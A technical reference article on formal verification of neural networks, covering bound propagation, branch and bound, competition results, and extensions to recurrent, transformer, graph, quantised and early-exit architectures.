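# Formal verification beyond plain feed-forward networks: early-exit classifiers, object detectors and reinforcement-learning policies

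## What a neural network verifier proves, and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Computer scientists developed it for programs and circuits, and over roughly the last fifteen years they have extended it to neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of numerical parameters learned from examples. A proof covers every input in a region, including the infinitely many that a finite set of tests would miss.

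Proofs about neural networks cover less than proofs about ordinary software. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program always terminates and returns the factorial of its input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that a comparable proof is unrealistic for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically. People therefore verify particular behaviours that they can define. For example, a small change to an image should not change its label, and a collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left.

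### The verification query

A verifier takes a network f, a set of inputs and a property that the output must have, and looks for an input in the set whose output lacks the property. It returns SAFE if it proves that no such input exists, UNSAFE if it finds one (a counterexample), and UNKNOWN if it runs out of time or its estimates are too coarse to decide. Papers often write UNSAT for SAFE and SAT for UNSAFE, because the solver's formula describes a counterexample and is unsatisfiable if none exists.

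Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an input x₀, say a photograph of a stop sign, and call the class that f predicts for it the winner w. The ε-ball around x₀ contains every input within distance ε of it; under the usual measure of distance, these are the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

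f(x)_w − f(x)_r > 0 for every x in the ε-ball and every runner-up r ≠ w.

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state this as a minimisation problem in which one finds the smallest margin between the winning class and the runner-up anywhere in the ball and checks that it is positive. Any guaranteed lower bound on the margin is enough for a proof if it is above zero, so the exact minimum is not needed.

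Many classifiers finish with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a robustness query can leave it out and compare the raw scores. A verifier has to include softmax when the property depends on the probability itself, such as a requirement that confidence exceed 0.9.

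A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers SAFE. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers UNKNOWN to everything is sound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical claim to both properties, made by the developers of a tool called PyRAT. They say that the limits it computes always enclose the true outputs, and that on ReLU networks (defined below) it always reaches a yes or a no eventually. The scoring of that annual competition shows that the field considers a wrong answer worse than no answer. In the latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct SAFE or UNSAFE earned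 10 points, an UNKNOWN earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150.

### Why an exact answer is expensive

Each layer of a plain feed-forward network multiplies the vector from the previous layer by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When its input is positive, a ReLU neuron is active and returns the input unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

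Once we fix which neurons are active, the whole network becomes a linear function, and a standard linear-programming solver can check the property quickly. Some neurons stay active, or stay inactive, over the entire input set, but each of the others may be active or inactive, so n undecided neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases to check.

No known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or"; the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes a negation, and 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. An extra pair of ReLUs per input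 keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1. A network that adds up the clause values over all n clauses can then output n if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Li and colleagues also report a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would.

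Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, and Katz and colleagues designed their algorithm, Reluplex, to take advantage of this. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear constraints. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and the algorithm temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function while it searches for a solution. It repairs these violations one by one, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a neuron only after that neuron has needed repair five times. It also tightens the limits on every variable, which often determines whether other neurons are active or inactive without further splits. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough.

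Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, two general-purpose solvers solved two each, and two others solved none. Harder properties took Reluplex much longer. One of them held on 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computation in total, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Solving time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. At one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

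Marabou kept the constraint-solving core of its predecessor, Reluplex. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) list Marabou among the many verifiers that now also rely on bound propagation.

### Bounds and splits on a network of two neurons

Bound propagation gives up exactness. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer from those of the layer before, and hopes that the limits on the output are tight enough to settle the query. A network small enough for pencil and paper shows how the main variants differ. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and two classes:

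- a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(1 − x);
- the first class scores a + b, the second 0.5 − a.

At x₀ = 0 the scores are 1 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first class. The query is whether it does so for every x between −1 and 1. Verifiers usually add the comparison to the network as one more linear layer, which here computes the margin m = (a + b) − (0.5 − a) = 2a + b − 0.5, so the property to check is m > 0.

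Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one independent interval per neuron. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of every term with a positive weight and the upper limit of every term with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. Since x lies in [−1, 1], a lies in [0, 1], and since 1 − x lies in [0, 2], so does b. The lower limit on the margin is therefore 2·0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the result is UNKNOWN, even though no counterexample exists. The calculation combined a = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with b = 0, which requires x = 1, and no input satisfies both. IBP does not track such dependencies between neurons, and the error compounds from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that IBP bounds can be quite weak for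 general networks, but found that including the IBP bound in a network's training objective makes the bound tight, with little computation.

CROWN, a family of methods, remembers the connections by using linear functions of the input in place of plain intervals. If a neuron's input z can fall anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

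It then substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the output has a linear bound in terms of x alone. In the example, b never switches off, so b = 1 − x exactly, and only a needs the lower line a ≥ αx. This gives

m ≥ 2αx + (1 − x) − 0.5 = (2α − 1)x + 0.5.

The bound drops to −0.5 at x = 1 when α = 0 and at x = −1 when α = 1, which is no better than IBP. When α = ½, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5 everywhere, which proves the property. Standard CROWN picks the slopes by a rule of thumb. A refinement, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent, the same technique that trains networks.

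In larger networks, some slack often remains whatever slopes are chosen, and the verifier then has to split. Suppose it splits on neuron a. In the inactive case, x ≤ 0, so a = 0, b lies in [1, 2], and the margin m is at least 0.5. In the active case, x ≥ 0 and a = x exactly, so m = 2x + (1 − x) − 0.5 = x + 0.5, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the answer is SAFE. Intervals alone would have failed in the active case because they still allow a = b = 0, which is one reason to combine splitting with linear bounds.

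Branch and bound repeats that step. It computes bounds for a query and drops the query if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise, it splits the query on an undecided neuron or cuts the input set in two, then bounds each part. If it finds a concrete counterexample, it stops and returns UNSAFE. For ReLU networks the procedure is complete, because after enough splits no undecided neuron remains and each case is linear.

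The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this search with fast linear bounds on graphics processors. It won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 of them as SAFE. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 544. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. Ladner and colleagues report that even on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

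### The model, the machine and bugs in the verifier

All of these proofs concern a function on real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision with downward rounding, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. They built networks with a hidden backdoor that such details of the hardware and software trigger, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attacker must control the network's weights. In a network without such tampering, rounding should matter mainly where the margin is already close to zero.

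Most verifiers compute in floating point themselves, which adds a second source of error. LeCates and Wu state that their tool's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding error.

Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a published program that certifies robustness from a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. A bug then made the program compute a limit that was far too small, and it certified about 98% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust. For 8,682 of the images certified as robust, they found a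 counterexample within the certified radius. To avoid such bugs, they wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Few verifiers have had that treatment, but the competition catches some verifier errors. In 2026 it recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Disagreement between tools exposes such errors only when one tool produces a valid counterexample, so the organisers also include queries with known answers. One set encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does.

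### Four assumptions

The methods above rest on four features of the setting, and the architectures in the rest of this reference each lack at least one.

The verifier assumes that the same layers run on every input. Early-exit networks break this assumption because an input that reaches high confidence at an intermediate output never passes through the later layers. Cascades also break it, because one model's output decides which model runs next. A competition benchmark on database indexes started from a tree of small networks in which the first picks the second. Its contributors trained a single larger network to replace the tree because, in their explanation reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, verifiers handle such a "switch" badly or not at all.

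A verifier assumes that every operation is piecewise linear, like ReLU, or easy to enclose between simple bounds. Attention layers fit this assumption poorly because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input and apply softmax in the middle of the network, where a verifier cannot leave it out as it can at the output.

The output property is assumed to be linear, or a combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Object detectors break this assumption because the standard measure of a correct box, intersection over union, is a ratio of two areas. A common workaround is to add this calculation to the network as extra layers and check a linear property of the result, which moves the difficulty to the second assumption. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, accepts nonlinear properties and queries about several networks at once, but a tool still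 needs a method for answering them.

The verifier assumes that the network runs once. A reinforcement-learning policy breaks this assumption because it runs repeatedly, and each action changes the state it observes next. A guarantee about one decision may therefore not hold for a whole sequence of decisions.

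## Recurrent, attention-based, graph and other networks

Researchers have extended verification to many other architectures, usually by rewriting the unsupported part as a larger feed-forward network or by deriving linear bounds for an operation that earlier verifiers could not handle. Rewriting can produce a very large network, and bounds for a new operation are often loose, so verifiers return UNKNOWN for more queries.

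### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a stream of sensor readings, one element at a time. It keeps a vector called the hidden state and updates it at every step:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

Here xₜ is the t-th element of the sequence, σ is an activation function, and W, U and b are the same at every step. For a sequence of fixed length, writing out the updates one after another ("unrolling") gives a feed-forward network with one copy of the layer per step. Any verifier that supports σ can process this network.

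Unrolling multiplies the work. If 20 neurons remain undecided at each step, a sequence of 50 steps has 1,000 undecided neurons to split on. The bounds also loosen with length, because each step starts from the estimates of the step before. Suppose the hidden state is a point (p, q) and every step rotates it by 45 degrees:

p′ = (p − q)/√2 and q′ = (p + q)/√2.

A rotation leaves the size of a set of points unchanged, but interval bounds don't capture the link between p and q, so they widen by a factor of √2 at every step. After 20 steps, the true set is the original square turned upside down, but the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. CROWN's linear bounds would be exact for this rotation. With a ReLU after each rotation, every undecided neuron would add some slack, which later steps carry forward and may magnify.

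The most widely used recurrent design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, brings a further difficulty. It has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to let in:

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g and hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ).

The gates f, i and o and the candidate value g all depend on the input and the previous hidden state. Each of the three products therefore multiplies two variable quantities, which no ReLU layer does. *POPQORN* (Ko and colleagues, 2019) handles this by bounding combinations such as sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) directly between two planes. *Cert-RNN* (Du and colleagues, 2021) derives tighter planes case by case. On a recurrent network with 32 hidden units that reads handwritten digits as sequences, its certified radius was on average 1.86 times the POPQORN radius.

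A verifier can avoid unrolling by using an invariant, which is a set S of hidden states that contains the starting state and that the network cannot leave under any allowed input. If every state in S gives an acceptable output, the property holds for sequences of any length. For example, the interval [0, 2] is an invariant of the one-neuron network hₜ = ReLU(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with h₀ = 0 and inputs between 0 and 1, because a state of at most 2 leads to a next state of at most 0.5 · 2 + 1 = 2. Checking the invariant takes one query about one copy of the layer, whereas unrolling needs a new and larger query for every length.

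*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks Using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) automates the search for invariants and reports speed-ups of orders of magnitude over unrolling. The method returns UNKNOWN if the search fails, or if the invariant is so large that it includes states that violate the property but that the network never reaches.

Some designers avoid recurrence. In one competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace, networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings over time. The networks are convolutional, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and read a fixed window of time steps all at once. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 queries about them in 2026. Such a network can't use readings from before the window, but standard tools can still handle it.

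### Linear bounds for a product

LSTMs multiply gates by states, and attention layers multiply several pairs of variable quantities, so verifiers for both need linear bounds on a product xy. The standard bounds, McCormick's inequalities, follow from the fact that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. Let x lie between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all at least zero. Expanding (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives xy − cx − ay + ac ≥ 0, which is the first line below, and the other three pairings give the rest:

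- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

The right-hand sides are linear in x and y, so a verifier can substitute them backwards through the network just as it does with the two lines that bound a ReLU.

For x in [0, 2] and y in [1, 3], the product at x = 1, y = 2 is 2, while both lower bounds give 1 and both upper bounds give 3. The error is largest at this point. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the four inequalities together limit the error to (b − a)(d − c)/4. Halving both ranges divides this maximum error by four, so branch and bound quickly tightens the bounds on products.

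CROWN-style substitution is less accurate because it uses only one lower and one upper plane at a time. At the corner x = b, y = d, the first lower bound is too low by (b − a)(d − c), while the second is exact. Any weighted average of the two lower planes is also a valid bound, so a verifier can tune the weight by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes the slope of the lower bound on a ReLU.

Products also occur outside LSTMs and attention. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a network's proposed settings for an electricity grid respect the physical constraints. It encodes those constraints as extra network layers with quadratic and trigonometric functions. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries.

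### Transformers

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. They also process images: a vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats them as a sequence. In each attention layer, every position i produces three vectors, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all linear functions of the previous layer's output. The layer then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, pᵢⱼ = softmax(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₙ)ⱼ, outputᵢ = pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢₙvₙ,

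where d is the length of a query vector and n the number of positions. The score sᵢⱼ determines how strongly position i draws on position j. Variable quantities meet in a product twice, once between queries and keys and once between weights and values, with a softmax in between. The number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. An image of 32 × 32 pixels cut into patches of 8 × 8 gives 16 positions and 256 scores per attention head (a copy of this calculation with its own queries, keys and values).

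*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi and colleagues, 2020) gave linear bounds for each of these operations, including planes for the dot products. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), the dot products still strongly affect how much a verifier can prove, because they appear throughout the network. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert and colleagues (2021) replaced intervals and planes with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that represent how quantities vary together. Their certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. One exact approach replaces softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative, and solves the whole problem with an optimiser for quadratic constraints, but it scales less well.

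Softmax has simple interval bounds. A weight pᵢ rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, so it is lowest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and highest in the opposite case. With three scores that each range over [−1, 1], every weight lies between 0.063 and 0.787. These bounds are exact for each weight alone but loose for all three together, because the weights always sum to 1 and the three upper bounds sum to 2.36.

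A verifier can instead build linear bounds from the parts of the formula. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so a tangent bounds each from below and a chord bounds it from above. McCormick's planes then bound the product of the two, though each of these steps adds slack.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact and efficient way to minimize a weighted sum c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ of the softmax weights p, which is mostly what a verifier needs. The coefficients c depend on how the later layers use the weights. If all scores but one stay fixed, the sum has the form (A + cᵢeˢ)/(B + eˢ), which either only rises or only falls as the score s grows. The minimum is therefore reached with every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2ⁿ combinations, but at the minimum the scores with large coefficients are at their lower limits and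 those with small coefficients are at their upper limits. A verifier can therefore sort the coefficients and try only the possible cut-off points between the two groups, of which there are about n.

With the three scores above and coefficients 0, 1 and 2, the separate interval bounds give only 0.190, while the exact minimum is 0.320. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that score intervals alone cannot yield a tighter bound, so further progress needs extra information, such as correlations between scores, or between scores and the values they weight. On small attention models for three standard image datasets, their verifier matched or outperformed α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

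The transformers that verifiers can handle remain tiny by current standards. The vision-transformer benchmark in the 2025 and 2026 competitions uses two networks with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Its contributors deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear once training ends. Both networks classify about 60% of unperturbed test images correctly. Each query allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level, and has a time limit of 100 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries on this benchmark and all 18 queries on a convolutional network with 138 million parameters.

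That comparison overstates the gap, because the transformer benchmark excludes queries that a basic CROWN-like method proves easily, and some queries about the large network change only one pixel. Still, the comparison suggests that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The same competition included much larger networks that generate a road image from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in it. They have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some use vision transformers. With only five inputs to vary, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries, 8 of them as SAFE. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) addresses a newer target, larger language models.

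For text, one common approach is to verify only a small network that classifies a large model's output. In a benchmark called safeNLP, a transformer turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts these vectors into two classes. One version of the task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The contributors generated paraphrases and misspellings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their vectors, and the verifier then checked the small network over the whole box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries in 2026, 418 as SAFE and 662 as UNSAFE. A counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any real sentence. The vector of a new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

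### Graph networks

Graph neural networks work on data such as molecules, social networks or sets of dependent tasks, where nodes carry numerical features and edges connect them. At each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, adds or averages them, and passes the result through a small network that all nodes share. A common form is

H′ = ReLU(A H W),

where the rows of H hold the node vectors, A records which nodes are connected, and W is a matrix of learned weights.

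If the edges are fixed and only the features vary, A is a constant. Each layer is then linear apart from the ReLUs, and the network is an ordinary feed-forward network with one copy of the layer per node. Existing verifiers can be applied to it directly, although a large graph produces a large network.

Uncertain edges are much harder. An attacker might add a false friendship to a social network, for example, which changes an entry of A from 0 to 1. From the second layer on, A multiplies features that also vary, so the layer contains products of two variables. McCormick's inequalities are exact when one of the two is 0 or 1, but the verifier still has to split on every uncertain edge. A graph of 100 nodes has 4,950 possible edges, and there are more than 12 million ways to change two of them. Many networks also divide by the number of neighbours, which changes with the edges and adds another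 nonlinearity.

Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every graph network that classifies whole graphs, whether some graph of any size leads to a given kind of output, provided that the node labels are expressive enough and nodes can have enough neighbours. This is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness, which allows an algorithm that always finishes but may take very long. They also showed that robustness is decidable for networks that classify single nodes if the number of neighbours is limited, because the output of a fixed number of layers then depends only on a bounded part of the graph. If the graph is fixed, verification is decidable but still takes the usual exponential time.

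Job scheduling shows what people may want to prove about a graph network. A computing cluster runs many jobs, each with stages that depend on one another, and a scheduler decides which stage runs next. Decima, a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, represents the stages as nodes and the dependencies as edges. It has only about 12,700 parameters, but it passes information from stage to stage along the dependencies, so a long chain of stages makes a deep calculation.

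*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduces Vegas, a framework for verifying this scheduler. One of the properties it checks is strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain by misreporting what their jobs need. This requires comparing the scheduler's choices for honest and dishonest reports, rather than checking whether a label stays the same. Vegas first analyses a simplified network that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. If the proof fails, it refines the simplification or calls an exact solver, and it can reuse part of one proof in a related query. Wu and colleagues verified properties of single decisions and of several decisions in a row, and reported a significant speed-up over earlier methods.

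### Quantised and binarised networks

Quantised networks replace real numbers with low-precision integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and energy. Rounding after each layer turns the original continuous function into one with small steps, so a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the quantised one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, found that a network that is robust at one number of bits may lose that robustness at a higher number. Verifiers can encode the integer arithmetic exactly as logical formulas over bits, but Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that exact verification is PSPACE-hard when properties are stated over bits. Most computer scientists believe that this makes it harder than the NP-complete problem for real-valued networks.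 The paper's improvements to the encoding still made solvers up to three orders of magnitude faster.

Binarised networks are the extreme case, with weights and often activations of only −1 or 1. A neuron with n such inputs multiplies each by its weight, adds the products and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. If m inputs match their weights, the products sum to m − (n − m) = 2m − n, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when m ≥ (n − b)/2. Counting conditions like this can be translated into purely logical formulas and given to SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a formula.

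Bound propagation works poorly on binarised networks because the sign function jumps. When the input varies slightly around zero, a ReLU's output also varies slightly, but a sign neuron's output can switch between −1 and 1. The results of the 2026 competition are consistent with this. Its benchmark has three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, with roughly 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and 45 queries that allow pixel values to change by between 1 and 15 levels out of 255. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries, no tool proved any query SAFE, and the other nine remained open. General-purpose verifiers have not yet been shown to certify binarised networks of this size.

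### Neural ODEs and segmentation networks

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the fixed sequence of layers with a network g that gives the rate at which the state h changes, dh/dt = g(h). The output is the state after a set time T, which a numerical solver computes in small steps. If two states can drift apart at a rate of at most L times their distance, the gap between them can grow by a factor of e^(LT), which is about 7.4 for L = 2 and T = 1, so simple bounds quickly become useless as T increases. Many solvers also adapt their step size to the input, so different inputs take different numbers of steps, somewhat as in an early-exit network. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equation*, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2022) computed a set containing every state that the equation can reach. In *Efficient Certified Training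 and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri and colleagues (2023) restricted the solver to a discrete set of step sizes and represented all its possible paths as one graph. The computation needed for the analysis had previously grown exponentially with both the number of dimensions and T. With their method, it grew linearly with the number of dimensions and roughly with the square of T. They applied the method to small greyscale images and medical time series.

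Semantic segmentation networks assign a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Each pixel needs the same linear comparisons as in ordinary classification, so the main obstacle is their number. An image of 64 × 84 pixels with 11 classes needs 53,760 comparisons. These networks also shrink the image and enlarge it again, so a verifier needs rules for the enlarging layers. In *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, Tran and colleagues (2021) tested their method on images of that size showing several handwritten digits. They represented the possible outputs by sets with linear constraints and tightened the bounds by solving an adjustable share of the linear programs. They reported the percentage of pixels they could prove robust, because a single uncertain pixel would make an all-or-nothing verdict fail. NNV, a verification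 tool from Vanderbilt University, includes this analysis and now also offers a statistical method for larger images. The statistical method samples inputs, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, so it is not a proof in the sense used here.

### Which architectures the competition tests

A verifier can handle an architecture only if it supports every operation in it. Adding an operation to Luna, the bound propagator that LeCates and Wu describe, requires a rule for reading it from the network file, an interval rule and a linear relaxation. Their list of supported operations includes convolution, ReLU and sigmoid, but not softmax or the product of two variables, so Luna cannot yet process attention.

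Larger tools cover more types of network. According to their developers, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT handle recurrent networks and transformers, and NNV handles recurrent, graph, segmentation and neural-ODE networks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent, graph, segmentation or neural-ODE network, so the competition does not compare tools on these networks.

The competition has still moved towards less conventional networks. A benchmark enters its regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. In the 2025 round, documented by Kaulen and colleagues, the vision-transformer, traffic-sign and object-detection benchmarks were all in the extended track. The vision-transformer and traffic-sign benchmarks joined the regular track in 2026, along with the detection benchmark YOLO. However, few tools can handle them. Of the 13 entrants in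 2026, six settled at least one transformer query, five at least one YOLO query and three at least one traffic-sign query.

YOLO is a family of object detectors, and the benchmark uses a much reduced version of the second generation, with input images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property requires at least one predicted box to keep the same object with enough confidence, but it does not require the box to stay in the right place. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. A second detection benchmark, based on Chinese traffic signs, has 39 queries in which only two inputs vary. Four tools settled all of them, 11 as SAFE and 28 as UNSAFE.

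On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 queries as SAFE, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result needs caution because the contributors had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Elsewhere in the track, 10 of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a counterexample. The result also affects the ranking, because the organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, which left α,β-CROWN with 61.5.

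False proofs have earned credit before. In 2025, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the same set of 200 image queries, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. Under an alternative scoring that accepted counterexamples missing the required violation by a tiny rounding error, NNV had 19 wrong answers in the regular track. NNV reported 93 proofs on that benchmark in 2026.

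Such checks matter more as verifiers become easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It settled 3,108 queries in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

For each architecture, the table lists the main obstacle, a technique that addresses it, and an example of the scale researchers have reached.

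| Architecture | Obstacle | Technique | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks and LSTMs | Bounds loosen with sequence length; gates multiply variable quantities | Unrolling with planes around products; invariants | Digit sequences with 32 hidden units; speech classifiers remain less common targets |
| Transformers | Products of variable quantities; softmax inside the network | McCormick planes; exact optimisation over softmax scores | 123 of 200 queries on networks of up to 76,000 parameters; larger image generators with five inputs |
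| Graph networks | Uncertain edges; undecidable questions over graphs of unlimited size | Fixed or bounded graphs; simplification and refinement | A job scheduler with about 12,700 parameters |
| Quantised networks | Rounding at every layer | Exact encoding of integer arithmetic | Solvers up to three orders of magnitude faster than before |
| Binarised networks | Activations that jump between −1 and 1 | Counting conditions for SAT solvers | No proofs and 36 counterexamples on 45 queries, with up to 1.8 million parameters |
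| Neural ODEs | Continuous time; step sizes that depend on the input | Enclosing all reachable states; a graph of solver paths | Small greyscale images and medical time series |
| Segmentation networks | One classification per pixel | Sets with linear constraints; a percentage of proved pixels | Images of 64 × 84 pixels with 11 classes |

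## Early-exit classifiers

An early-exit network has extra classifiers, called exits, at some of its intermediate layers. Each exit is small and scores every class. The network computes its layers in order, and if the highest score at an exit passes a preset threshold T, it returns the class with that score and skips the remaining layers. If no exit's highest score passes the threshold, the input continues to the last layer, which always gives an answer. According to *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026), designers usually measure confidence by the highest softmax score and have added exits to image classifiers, transformers and large language models.

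Early exits are mainly meant to save time on easy inputs. In one network described below, which recognises handwritten digits, 9,772 of 10,000 test images leave at the first exit. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020) add in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* that such networks are less prone to overfitting and that their layers can run on several machines.

In *Bridging Efficiency and Safety*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025) redefine local robustness for networks with early exits and give two algorithms for checking it with an existing verifier. They also argue that adding exits to an ordinary network can make it easier to verify.

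### Robustness when inputs leave at different exits

A standard robustness query compares the class scores at the last layer. For an early-exit network, this comparison can report false counterexamples or miss real ones. For example, a network with two classes, one exit and T = 0.9 might give the winner a score of 0.95 at the exit and 0.40 at the last layer for some input in the ε-ball. The network stops at the exit and returns the winner without computing the last-layer scores. A verifier that examines only the last layer finds the runner-up ahead by 0.60 to 0.40 and reports a false counterexample.

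Checking only the last layer may also cause the opposite, more dangerous error of returning SAFE for a network that is not robust. If the runner-up scores 0.95 at the exit, the network returns the wrong class, but the check misses this input if the last layer would have scored the winner higher.

Elboher and colleagues therefore define a counterexample by the exit at which the wrong answer appears. Let w be the class that the early-exit network predicts for the original input, and let pₑ(x)_c be the score of class c at exit e. An input x in the ε-ball is a counterexample if, for some exit e and some runner-up r,

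pₑ(x)_r > T, and pⱼ(x)_w ≤ T for every exit j before e.

The last layer has no threshold, so the runner-up there only needs to score higher than the winner. The condition on the earlier exits stays the same. Each exit can have its own threshold.

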